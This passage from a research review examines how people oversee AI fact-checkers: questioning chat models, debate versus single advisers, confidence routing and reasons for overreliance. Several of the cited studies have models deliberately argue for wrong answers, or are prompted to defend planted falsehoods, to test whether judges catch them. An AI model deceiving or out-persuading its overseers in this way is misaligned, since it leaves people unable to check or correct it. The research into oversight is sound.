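A chat window lets readers choose what the model explains. Someone checking the claim about Marl Bridge could ask which month the bridge reopened, and the answer "February 1912" would show that the model's verdict was wrong. Readers can't question a fixed explanation this way. Questions may also reveal contradictions, which helped some readers in the 2023 experiment catch GPT-3.5's errors.

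But the reply might be that ten months is less than a year, so the claim holds, and a reader who had noticed the problem might then drop the objection. Each reply is another chance for the reader to be persuaded. A reader who gets a fluent answer to every question may also feel more certain than one who has read a single paragraph.

Experiments with chat models give some support to both expectations. People seem to do best when they ask for facts they can check or reason from, and worst when they ask a model to justify a wrong verdict.

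### People who did better than the model they questioned

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people an unreliable chat model built by Anthropic and let them question it however they liked. One group answered exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge. The other answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question, which was too little time to read the story. Every question had four possible answers, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

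| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, using the best-rated of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote among four people questioning the model, weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People who questioned the model beat its best score by about 10 points on both tasks. This is complementary performance, and people who read fixed explanations in the 2023 experiment did not achieve it.

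The participants' notes suggest how they did it. They learned to trust the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for facts and definitions before they asked about the question itself, and one wrote that this avoided being "primed into believing false answers". To check whether the model contradicted itself, they also asked it whether each possible answer was true or false, resetting its memory of the conversation in between. Conversations about exam questions averaged 10.9 turns and two resets.

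In the story task, participants had the text on their screens. They asked the model for a quotation containing the answer, then looked for it in the story. Even when the model only paraphrased, it often mentioned a name or object they could search for. The model thus helped them find evidence, much as the quotation display later helped raters at Google.

The experiment had no group that read a fixed explanation, so it can't show how much of the gain came from asking questions. Some of it may have come from access to the model's knowledge. The results also come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out a fifth person in each group, who scored 84% or 89% without help, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model.

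Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning worked. People checking real claims rarely get this feedback. The feedback may not have mattered much here, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

The model also made participants more confident. Their average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, slightly more than their accuracy did. The combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong. Bowman and colleagues saw some people accept plausible but false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

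A later experiment by Recchia and colleagues did not repeat the gain. People who chatted with a model were less accurate than the model alone. But each person had only four questions, while participants in the earlier experiment had 100 to practise on and a model that was wrong often enough that doubting it was useful.

### Questioning an adviser who may be lying

Bowman and colleagues' model had been trained to be helpful. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues instead studied how well people can question an adviser who is trying to mislead them. They used science-fiction stories from the same collection as Parrish and colleagues. Judges chose between two possible answers to each question without being able to read the story.

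They compared debate with consultancy and let judges ask questions in both, as Rahman and colleagues later did. All the advisers had read the story. Judges decided when to stop, and each extra round slightly reduced their score. Some of the advisers were people, mostly student debaters from New York University, and others were copies of GPT-4.

| Format | Sessions | Accuracy | Average number of rounds |
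|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| One GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

Debate led to more correct judgements than consultancy when the advisers were human (p = 0.04), and debates were about a third shorter. There was no significant difference when GPT-4 replaced the human advisers.

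When judges questioned dishonest advisers, they caught GPT-4 in 87% of the sessions where it argued for the wrong answer, but caught people in only 60%. By a rough calculation, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 in clumsy lies, or got it to make a good case for the right answer. The human advisers were better at deception, and a current model might be more like them than like the GPT-4 of 2023.

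Questioning didn't make judges good at recognising honesty. They rejected the right answer about a quarter of the time when GPT-4 argued for it. They knew any adviser might be lying, and failing to catch a lie doesn't prove that the adviser is honest.

Michael and colleagues also examined the sessions in which judges chose the wrong answer. In 13 of the roughly 25 such sessions with a single human adviser, the judge had failed to get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence. A judge who hasn't read the story may not know what to ask for. In a debate, the opposing adviser has read it and can quote the passage that the other left out.

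Judges of single advisers were often too confident as well. The scoring system rewarded them for placing a high probability on the right answer and penalised confident mistakes heavily. They chose the right answer 74% of the time, but on average they would have scored better by rating the two answers equally likely at the start and asking no questions.

Debate's lead over questioning again depends on how often the single adviser is wrong, which was half the time here. With human advisers, the published figures imply that judges were right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest. If that rate and the 60% rate for dishonest advisers held for an adviser that was right more often, then by the accuracy formula, questioning would overtake debate once the adviser was right about 86% of the time. Judges would still miss 40% of the adviser's wrong answers.

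### Reading a debate or taking part in it

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) more directly compared questioning a model with reading a fixed explanation. The study used the same collection of stories, again hidden from the judges, but all the advisers were AI models. In the trials with people, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and selected the most persuasive one. The judges were 21 people selected partly for how well they explained their decisions.

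In the static debates, judges read a finished transcript of three rounds. In the interactive debates, they could comment or ask a question after each round, and both debaters saw what the judges wrote. Accuracy was identical in the two formats, which surprised Khan and colleagues because judges in the interactive debates could direct the debaters to whatever they were most unsure about.

One possible reason is that the debaters were already questioning each other. A judge who reads an argument followed by an informed rebuttal may have few useful questions left. The result therefore doesn't show that questions would be useless to someone who has only one model's explanation.

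The researchers also tested two forms of consultancy. A human judge either questioned a single adviser live or read a transcript of GPT-4-Turbo questioning one. Judges were more accurate with debate than with either form, but the evidence for a difference was stronger for the transcripts (p = 0.001) than for the live conversations (p = 0.048). Since the two debate formats were equally accurate, people who asked their own questions may have done slightly better than those who read a model's questions. But a difference in the number of judgements could also explain the gap in p-values. Both forms contained questions and replies, so neither was an ordinary fixed explanation.

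Across formats, people were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Mistakes with a single adviser most often happened because the judge didn't get a dishonest adviser to produce the quotations that would have settled the question, a cause that Michael and colleagues had also found.

Khan and colleagues also found evidence for the worry about persuasion, though their judge was an AI. As they made single advisers more persuasive, the judge became less accurate, because the advisers improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. In debates, however, the judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. If people respond the same way, training a chat model to give convincing replies could make it harder to check by questioning.

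### When the reader can check the source

Neither of these story experiments directly tests ordinary fact-checking, because the judges could not open the source. They saw only what the advisers chose to quote, although software confirmed that the quotations matched the story. The researchers hid the stories to imitate a future in which AI systems know things that their supervisors can't check.

Someone checking a news claim can usually open the source page. If they ask the model which sentence supports its answer, they can read that sentence in context, which makes a selective quotation easier to spot. Bowman and colleagues' story task is closer to this situation, but it had a strict time limit and did not compare questioning a model with reading fixed text.

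A direct test would give everyone the same claims, sources and first explanation, but let only half ask follow-up questions. It would report separately how often people accepted right verdicts and caught wrong ones, and how long they took. Another group would search without either aid, to show whether either was better than searching alone. None of the three experiments described so far does this, so their accuracy figures don't show whether questioning a model would help fact-checkers catch more errors than reading a written explanation.

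The wording of the first reply would matter too. If the chat begins with a verdict and reasons, the reader sees the fixed explanation, and may be persuaded by it, before asking any questions. In the exam task, Bowman and colleagues gave participants an empty chat window to start with. They cite earlier work in which people and AI did worse together when the AI presented its answer before the person had tried the problem.

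### Doubts that the model talked people out of

In the Covid-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people could question a single AI adviser. Their accuracy hardly changed, but their confidence did. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the conversation, confidence rose about twice as much with the single adviser as with a debate (20.0% compared with 9.9%). This fits the worry that replies can strengthen a mistaken belief. But nobody in the experiment read a fixed explanation from the adviser, so the replies may have been no worse than a written one.

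Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people did while a chat model misled them. The 77 participants ranked items by how useful they would be for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes per task and could also use a search engine.

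Liu and colleagues had given the model, GPT-4, false information for each task. For the survival task, they gave it a wrong ranking and told it to provide convincing reasons for the ranking, such as that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. For the article, they gave it a summary with 11 altered facts and told it to keep to them if anyone objected. For the trip, they gave it 20 false statements about details such as admission prices. They measured overreliance in the article and trip tasks by how many of the falsehoods ended up in people's work. In the survival task, they compared each person's rankings with and without the chat model.

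A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and copying. Liu and colleagues split these recordings into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of the 154 groups, they focused on 18 that were reliably associated with high or low overreliance.

| Task | People who relied heavily on wrong output | People who relied on it less |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
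| Ranking survival items | Went back to the chat for each item | Read the chat's reply, then ranked the items on their own |
| Summarising an article | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Made small changes to particular words and sentences |

People who relied less on the model tended to read the article or the trip instructions carefully at the start. Several said they had their own outline or idea before they used the chat.

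In the survival task, nine people paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the chat window, asked the model about its ranking, and then accepted it. One question was "But there is no air on the moon?", a sound objection to taking matches. Another participant wrote that they discussed a disagreement with the model until "it convinced me". These people had noticed that something might be wrong, but they questioned the model that had made the error when they could have searched the web.

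Another participant, who relied little on the model, asked it what conditions were like on the moon and how each item could be used, then ranked the items alone. These questions resemble those that worked for Bowman and colleagues' participants. They gave the participant facts to reason from, whereas the nine hesitant people asked the model to justify a conclusion.

That difference could plausibly explain who was misled, but the study can't establish that it does. Liu and colleagues did not assign anyone to ask a particular kind of question, and people who knew more about the moon may have asked better questions and needed less help. The pattern of hesitation appeared in only one of the three tasks. The researchers inferred people's thoughts partly from their pauses and keystrokes and partly from brief descriptions they wrote afterwards.

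Questioning was less useful than it might otherwise be because the model was instructed to defend the falsehoods. Some models change their answers when a user objects. Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study found that their model readily accepted corrections, including mistaken ones. A reader can therefore learn little from whether a model stands by its answer, since it may defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Asking for a fact or a quotation gives the reader something to check elsewhere.

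### How often people question an answer

All of this matters only if people question the model. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined real conversations with chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The conversations came from one collection of chats that users had shared publicly and another of chats that users had agreed to contribute to research.

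Biswas and Lin found 368,644 cases in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message responded to it. They had a language model sort the users' replies into three types. *Checking* meant asking for a source, reasons or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering another one. *Accepting* meant carrying on without doing either.

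People checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers, but the rate varied greatly between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of the 18,847 conversations with at least five exchanges, people checked or challenged about 71% or more of the answers. These conversations were most common among requests for technical help and rare among requests for help with writing.

Users were only about 10% more likely to check an answer, rather than accept it, when it admitted uncertainty than when it did not. In technical conversations, they also challenged uncertain answers less often. The study was observational, so the answers may have differed in other ways that affected how people responded.

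The chatbots often gave users a reason to ask for sources. About 32% of the answers were flagged as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.3% contained a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because roughly a third of the 20 or so flagged answers that a person checked were false alarms. The saved conversations may also lack some sources that users saw on screen. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that many answers appealed to authority without giving users an easy way to check their claims.

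A check often ended after one question. In the message following a check, 43.8% of users carried on with the new answer, 21.9% asked for another check and 17.4% disputed the answer. The rest wrote something that didn't respond to a checkable claim. Biswas and Lin did not assess whether the answers were correct. Some people may have received good evidence, while others may have been persuaded to drop a sound doubt, like the nine participants in the survival task.

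The 28.7% is an imperfect measure of how carefully people check. It leaves out anyone who read an answer and wrote nothing more, and it counts people as accepting an answer if they verified it on another website without mentioning this in the chat. The model's labels were also imprecise. One person reviewed samples and agreed with 89% of the labels for checking, 92% for challenging and 81% for accepting. Nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

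Still, the figure shows how misleading an experiment could be if it required everyone to ask questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 claims, and people question right and wrong answers equally often, at the rate Biswas and Lin found. They would question about 14 of the errors and 273 of the right answers. For the other 36 errors, people would read only the model's first reply, just as they would read a fixed explanation. Paid raters would presumably ask more often. A trial comparing chat with fixed text should let people decide whether to ask anything, and its results should include those who never do.

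## Sending people only the claims the AI is unsure of

People who question an AI's right and wrong answers equally often spend most of their effort on right ones, because there are more of them. A system can instead choose what people check. In *confidence routing*, the designer sets a threshold for the AI's confidence score. The system keeps the AI's verdict on claims that score above the threshold and sends the rest to people. A short formula gives the benefit:

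**gain over the AI alone = share of claims sent to people × (people's accuracy on those claims − the AI's accuracy on them)**

Routing therefore works only if the AI is wrong more often when its confidence score is low, and if people are more accurate than the AI on the claims they receive. Even when the AI does badly on those claims, people may not do better, since the claims may be just as hard for them.

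The aid that works best across all claims may be a poor choice for the ones routed to people. A verdict with reasons helps people when it is right but misleads them when it is wrong, and the AI's reasoning is wrong most often on the routed claims.

### The gain on Google's sentences

Jain and colleagues tested routing on all 1,918 sentences in their collection. They measured their AI fact-checker's confidence as the share of its repeated runs that agreed on a verdict. In the first wave of the study, 475 people rated the sentences without the assistant, giving an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence.

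The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote among the raters on 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the vote, but its regression results fit the lower figure better.) Replacing the AI's ratings with people's would therefore lower accuracy on average.

On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, however, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of 10.8 points. These sentences are 14.6% of the total, so sending them to people adds 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, to the whole system's accuracy, raising it from 87.7% to the reported 89.3%. The gain is about 30 sentences, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.012). Routing also requires fewer ratings, with five for each of the 280 sentences, or 1,400, compared with 9,590 for the full set.

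Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave close to the best result on these same sentences, so the result is probably slightly better than it would be on new ones. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for setting the threshold. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

Routing can't correct the claims that the AI gets wrong with high confidence, because nobody checks them. Of the AI's roughly 236 errors, about 111 were among the 280 routed sentences and 125 were above the confidence threshold. Even if people had rated every routed sentence correctly, the system would have reached an accuracy of only about 93.5%. In the invented Marl Bridge example, the AI gave its wrong verdict a confidence of 82%, so with a 62% threshold nobody would have checked it. A company that trained a model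 on ratings from such a system would keep rewarding these mistakes.

### Quotations and majority votes

In the 2023 experiment and the Google experiment, displays with a verdict worked better than plain evidence once the AI was right about 70% to 74% of the time. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept and 60.5% of those it passed to people. A display with reasons and a verdict might therefore look best in a test on all the sentences, even though quotations were the better aid for the sentences people received.

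When Jain and colleagues tested the quotation display again with more ratings per sentence, the majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. The whole system reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% when it routed sentences to unaided raters.

Voting works well with quotations because most raters were right even when the AI was wrong. With the reasoning and verdict, fewer than half were, so a majority would usually repeat the AI's mistakes. If five raters judged each sentence independently, at the rates measured in the comparison of displays, their vote would be right on about 86% of the 280 sentences with quotations and 75% with the fuller display. The gap between individual raters was only 3.5 points. (Real raters aren't independent, so these figures are rough.)

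Some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from practice rather than the quotations. The unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the raters with quotations included people who had taken part in earlier experiments.

### What changed when raters had practised

A third round of experiments supports that suspicion. Jain and colleagues went back to the same pool of raters, many of whom now had experience with this task or similar ones. They tested one unaided group and three groups with the assistant, averaging 471 people each. Unaided individuals were now right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Their majority vote was right on 85.8%, still below the AI, so routing remained worthwhile.

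The next table compares the waves, using majority votes and the 62% threshold throughout. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the accuracy of the whole system.

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| First wave, no assistant | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Repeat experiment, quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, no assistant | about 78% | 90.3% |
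| Practised raters, quotations | about 80% | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, quotations, reasoning and verdict | about 71% | 89.3% |
| Practised raters, all of these and a confidence score | about 69% | 88.9% |

For practised raters, quotations raised the system's accuracy by only 0.2 points and had no significant effect on individual ratings. The full display with a verdict and confidence score made individual raters less accurate. Those who saw it were right on 70.0% of the 280 sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters (p = 0.004).

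The harm seems to go beyond those four points. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 74% to about 78% when raters worked unaided, but accuracy stayed at around 70% when they saw the full display. This is probably because the display led raters to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

Jain and colleagues conclude that the best aid changes as raters improve. People who have learned to find good evidence gain little from having it selected for them, and have more to lose by deferring to a weak verdict. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to practise, so some of the improvement may be due to better raters being more likely to come back. People could also take part in more than one of the third-wave experiments.

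The third wave also tested giving people different aids for different sentences. People could see quotations for the sentences the AI was least sure of and the full display for those it was moderately sure of, while the AI decided the rest alone. This did no better than using one aid throughout. The full display helps most on sentences where the AI is usually right, and the AI's own verdicts on those are already more accurate than people's judgements.

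### A smaller gain on other tasks

Xu and colleagues tried routing on a wider range of questions with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5. They asked it each question 20 times, took the most common answer, and averaged the confidence it stated for that answer. They set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the other 952, which avoids the weakness in the Google study. At least three people answered each question, and they could search the web and use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

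| Questions | People, majority vote | GPT-5-mini | Best routing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 factual questions that call for a web search | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| 180 questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| All 952 questions | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

Routing gained 0.4 points overall, or about four questions, three of which were factual. The study was far too small to confirm an effect of that size. Xu and colleagues put the chance of detecting it at 5.4%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. They left out of the routing tests 300 simpler factual questions they had also collected, because GPT-5-mini was right on 98.3% of those it was scored on and people had almost nothing to add.

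The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router, which picked the right answer whenever either the person or the AI had it, would have got about 78% of the questions right. The routing rules achieved almost none of this possible gain, because GPT-5-mini's confidence didn't indicate which questions to hand to people.

A confidence score can be accurate on average and still be useless for choosing which claims to send to people. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of claims and gives every claim a confidence of 70%. The score is perfectly *calibrated*, because it matches how often the AI is right. But it has no *discrimination*, because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so a threshold would send people either every claim or none. Xu and colleagues found that, on several of their tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence looked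 much the same for right and wrong answers.

Even if low confidence scores reliably showed when the AI was probably wrong, the system would also have to predict that a person would be right. For the factual questions, the wording may be a better guide than confidence. People correctly answered 12 questions that GPT-5-mini got wrong, and all 12 needed only one fact, such as the oldest film produced by the actress Catherine Deneuve. GPT-5-mini did better when it had to connect several facts, as in a question about who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. Twelve questions are too few to build a rule on, but Xu and colleagues suggest that the number of steps in a question could help decide whether a person or the AI should answer it.

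### Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues then tested aids on the questions the AI was least confident about, roughly the bottom tenth in most tasks. On the 122 used for testing, GPT-5-mini was right 37.7% of the time and unaided individuals 28.4%. At Google, people had beaten the AI on the sentences it was unsure of, but here they were no better than the AI, and probably worse, so there was little reason to expect that giving these questions to unaided people would improve accuracy.

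When people saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, matching the AI's. Their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions GPT-5-mini had answered correctly, and from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it had got wrong, though the second increase could be chance. About two-thirds of the overall gain therefore came from questions the AI had already got right, where the system could have kept its answer. With majority votes, accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

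The results differed between factual and reading questions, though there were very few of each. On 20 factual questions, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 45% without help to 30% with the two answers, the same as the AI's own score. On 16 questions about stories, it rose from 37.5% to 56.2%, still below the AI's 62.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that a proposed answer helps when readers can use it to work out what to look for in a long text, but does harm when checking is tedious and people use the answer as a shortcut.

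Another aid split each question into smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered those it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the model combined the answers. On the 20 factual questions, this method got 55% right, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for GPT-5-mini alone. People answered nearly half of the smaller questions in this set, usually ones about a single fact they could look up. The gain over unaided people was only two questions, but the method is promising because it asks people for evidence the AI lacks instead of their opinion of its answer.

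### More to gain, but no better routing

A larger follow-up found more questions on which people could help, but its routing did no better. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions and several kinds of safety check. They chose tasks on which both people and AI made many mistakes. The majority vote of three unaided people was right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%.

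People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0% accuracy. People shared fewer mistakes with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini than the two models shared with each other. At least with perfect routing, adding a group of people would therefore have helped more than adding a second model.

Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, model, aid and confidence measure. For each one, they counted only the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favours routing. Even so, routing scored an average of 0.3 points below using whichever was better on that task, the people or the AI, although some combinations gained. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, which is better than the 50% expected from guessing but wasn't enough for reliable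 routing.

Showing people three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order and with reasons, made it harder for them to correct its mistakes. On items Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On FACTS, a set of 300 factual questions, overall accuracy fell by 26.3 points. Sonnet wrote these suggestions without searching the web, so many may have been wrong. Shi and colleagues also caution that differences between the groups may explain part of the results.

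Routing didn't remove the harm from showing suggestions. Even after a routing rule had chosen between each individual's answer and Sonnet's, the share of Sonnet's errors corrected was about seven points lower for individuals who saw the suggestions than for those who didn't. Shi and colleagues recommend testing aids that show evidence without a verdict, and testing them on errors that the AI makes with high confidence, which routing may never send to people.

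### Telling people that the AI has passed on a claim

Designers of a routing system must also decide what to tell people about the handover. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with photographs from wildlife cameras. Each of 198 people judged whether animals were present in 80 photographs that an AI had passed on as uncertain. The photographs came with the AI's prediction, a note that the AI had deferred, both or neither.

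People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Seeing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy on average. On photographs the AI had misjudged, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% under the other conditions.

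Telling people that the AI has withheld its prediction can also change the kind of mistake they make. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians who received AI predictions on only some cases. Withholding the other predictions partly protected them from the AI's mistakes. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld its prediction made significantly more false negative errors, answering "no" when the right answer was "yes". A rater who learns that an AI couldn't settle a claim might also become too ready to call it false, or too ready to let it pass. Anyone adding such a note to a fact-checking tool would need to measure its effect on true and false claims separately.

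## Why people accept a wrong explanation

Researchers have proposed three accounts of why a person accepts a wrong explanation. The person may not have bothered to check it, may have had no way to check it, or may have stopped judging the claim once the AI gave a verdict. All three accounts predict that quotations will do less harm than an explanation with a verdict, but their predictions differ for people who see both.

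### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by being right. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because checking those explanations took about as much effort as doing the task alone. On their account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes the AI's answer easier to check.

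In five studies, 731 people had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which were hard to solve alone, it reduced overreliance. Written directions ("left, up, right") described the same path but were harder to follow, and they didn't reduce overreliance. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall. Only 15 people saw this version, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion.

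People in the fourth study also followed wrong suggestions less often when they were paid more. The 114 participants earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other. In the fifth study, people could give up part of a 10-cent reward to get an explanation, and they gave up nearly 2 cents more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

A maze path is an unusually good explanation because a wrong path always contains a visible error. An explanation of a false claim may contain no visible error, so the reader has to look elsewhere for the mistake. *eTracer* highlights contradicting evidence in red, which is the nearest equivalent to the maze path. The highlighting also helped people catch errors, but far from all of them.

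### The time it takes to find one error

If people accept wrong explanations because checking takes effort, they may check accurate models less, since each error takes longer to find. Suppose that checking a claim takes two minutes. Someone who checks every claim finds an error every 10 minutes on average if the AI errs on 20% of claims, and every 100 minutes if it errs on 2%.

**minutes per error met = minutes per check ÷ the AI's error rate**

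At $12 an hour and two minutes per check, finding one error costs $2 when the error rate is 20% and $20 when it is 2%. If the checker recognises only half of the errors, these costs double. To bring the $20 cost down to $2, an aid would have to cut the time per check to 12 seconds.

More accurate models therefore give people less reason to check, particularly raters who earn a fixed amount per claim and never hear about the errors they miss. This follows from Vasconcelos and colleagues' account but isn't one of their findings, because they didn't vary the AI's accuracy in this way. It assumes people have a rough idea of how often the AI is wrong.

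Accepting an AI's answer without checking it can be sensible. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If that person is unsure and defers to the AI, they have acted reasonably even if the AI turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would therefore judge a decision to rely on the AI by whether the AI was likely to do better than the person, regardless of the outcome.

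By that standard, some of the overreliance in the experiments was reasonable. It was harder to justify on the 280 sentences in the Google experiment, where unaided raters were more accurate than the AI. Even if always deferring to the AI is sensible for raters, a company that hires them to find its errors gains nothing from it.

### Whether the reader can confirm the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, they think being able to verify the answer matters more than whether the explanation accurately describes how the AI reached it.

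Highlighting text to explain an AI's answer doesn't always let the reader check it. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer at once. But an AI might call a film review positive and highlight its praise for the special effects, when the review ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can't tell from the highlighted praise whether the reviewer liked the film overall.

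Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three they also did so without explanations.

Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves when the results were already known, so the split may look cleaner than it is. They counted the experiment by Bowman and colleagues as allowing verification and the one by Parrish and colleagues as not allowing it, although both used long stories and quotations from them. There is a case for this, since Bowman and colleagues' participants had more time and could ask questions, but the distinction is easier to make once the results are known.

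Some explanations can confirm only one of the possible answers. An unbroken path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Claims about totals, such as the number of Bee Gees tours, have the same problem. Fok and Weld also consider the task of finding the nearest of a maze's three exits. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but showing the path to only one wouldn't. If they are right, claims that compare options need evidence about every option.

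### Finding information and recommending a decision

The automation account comes from research on people who work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work machines can take over into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. In fact-checking, a search engine acquires information, and a tool that picks out relevant quotations does some of the analysis. An AI that gives a verdict selects the decision, and a routing system that keeps that verdict without human review also carries it out.

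In experiments on tasks such as flying and process control, automation has tended to do the most harm when it selected an action as well as analysing information. People performed better while such automation was working, but they were less aware of the situation and coped worse when it failed. On this account, an explanation is dangerous mainly because it gives a verdict, so the person no longer has to decide for themselves.

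People also become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In fact-checking experiments, people usually check one claim at a time and have nothing else to do, so the results may underestimate how often a busy editor would accept a wrong verdict.

### Where the predictions differ

| What changes | Cost account | Verifiability account | Automation account |
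|---|---|---|---|
| People see quotations alone | Helps if it saves them a search | Helps if the quotations settle the claim | Does little harm, because people still decide |
| People see a verdict and reasons, without sources | Misleads them, because checking still requires a search | Misleads them, because they can't confirm the answer | Misleads them, because the AI has already decided |
| People see quotations and a verdict | Does little harm if checking is quick | Does little harm if the quotations settle the claim | Still misleads them |
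| People earn more for being right | Reduces overreliance | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Experiments with language models differ in their results when quotations are shown with a verdict. Google's raters followed many wrong verdicts even with the quotations on the same screen, which supports the automation account. In the Copenhagen experiment, people declined to use most of the wrong verdicts, which fits the other two accounts better. A wrong verdict may do less harm when the evidence against it is as easy to find as it was in Copenhagen.

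Higher pay reduced overreliance on the maze tasks, but a bonus did not reduce it when Jain and colleagues offered one to Google's raters. The way people were paid may explain the difference. Each correct maze earned money, while the raters earned the bonus only if they reached a target, which may have been too high for them.

Results on difficult tasks also conflict. Explanations helped most in the hardest mazes, but Irons and colleagues found early signs that they increased overreliance most when answers combined several facts. The verifiability account can explain both results. People could trace the AI's path through the maze, but people reading explanations of its answers didn't have the article to check them against.

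Low effort can't explain why some people check the evidence and still accept an error. The freelancers in the study by Recchia and colleagues, for example, became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them. Low effort could explain why people in the 2023 experiment spent no longer on wrong explanations than on right ones, and why explanations led people in Copenhagen to open fewer extracts.

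Practised raters at Google should have needed less effort to check claims, and so been harder to mislead, but the full display with a verdict and confidence score still made them less accurate. This result is also hard to explain by the effort of checking, and the automation account fits it better.

### Asking for a judgement first

If seeing a verdict stops people judging for themselves, a tool could ask for their judgement first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with two other ways of making people think before they follow an AI. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

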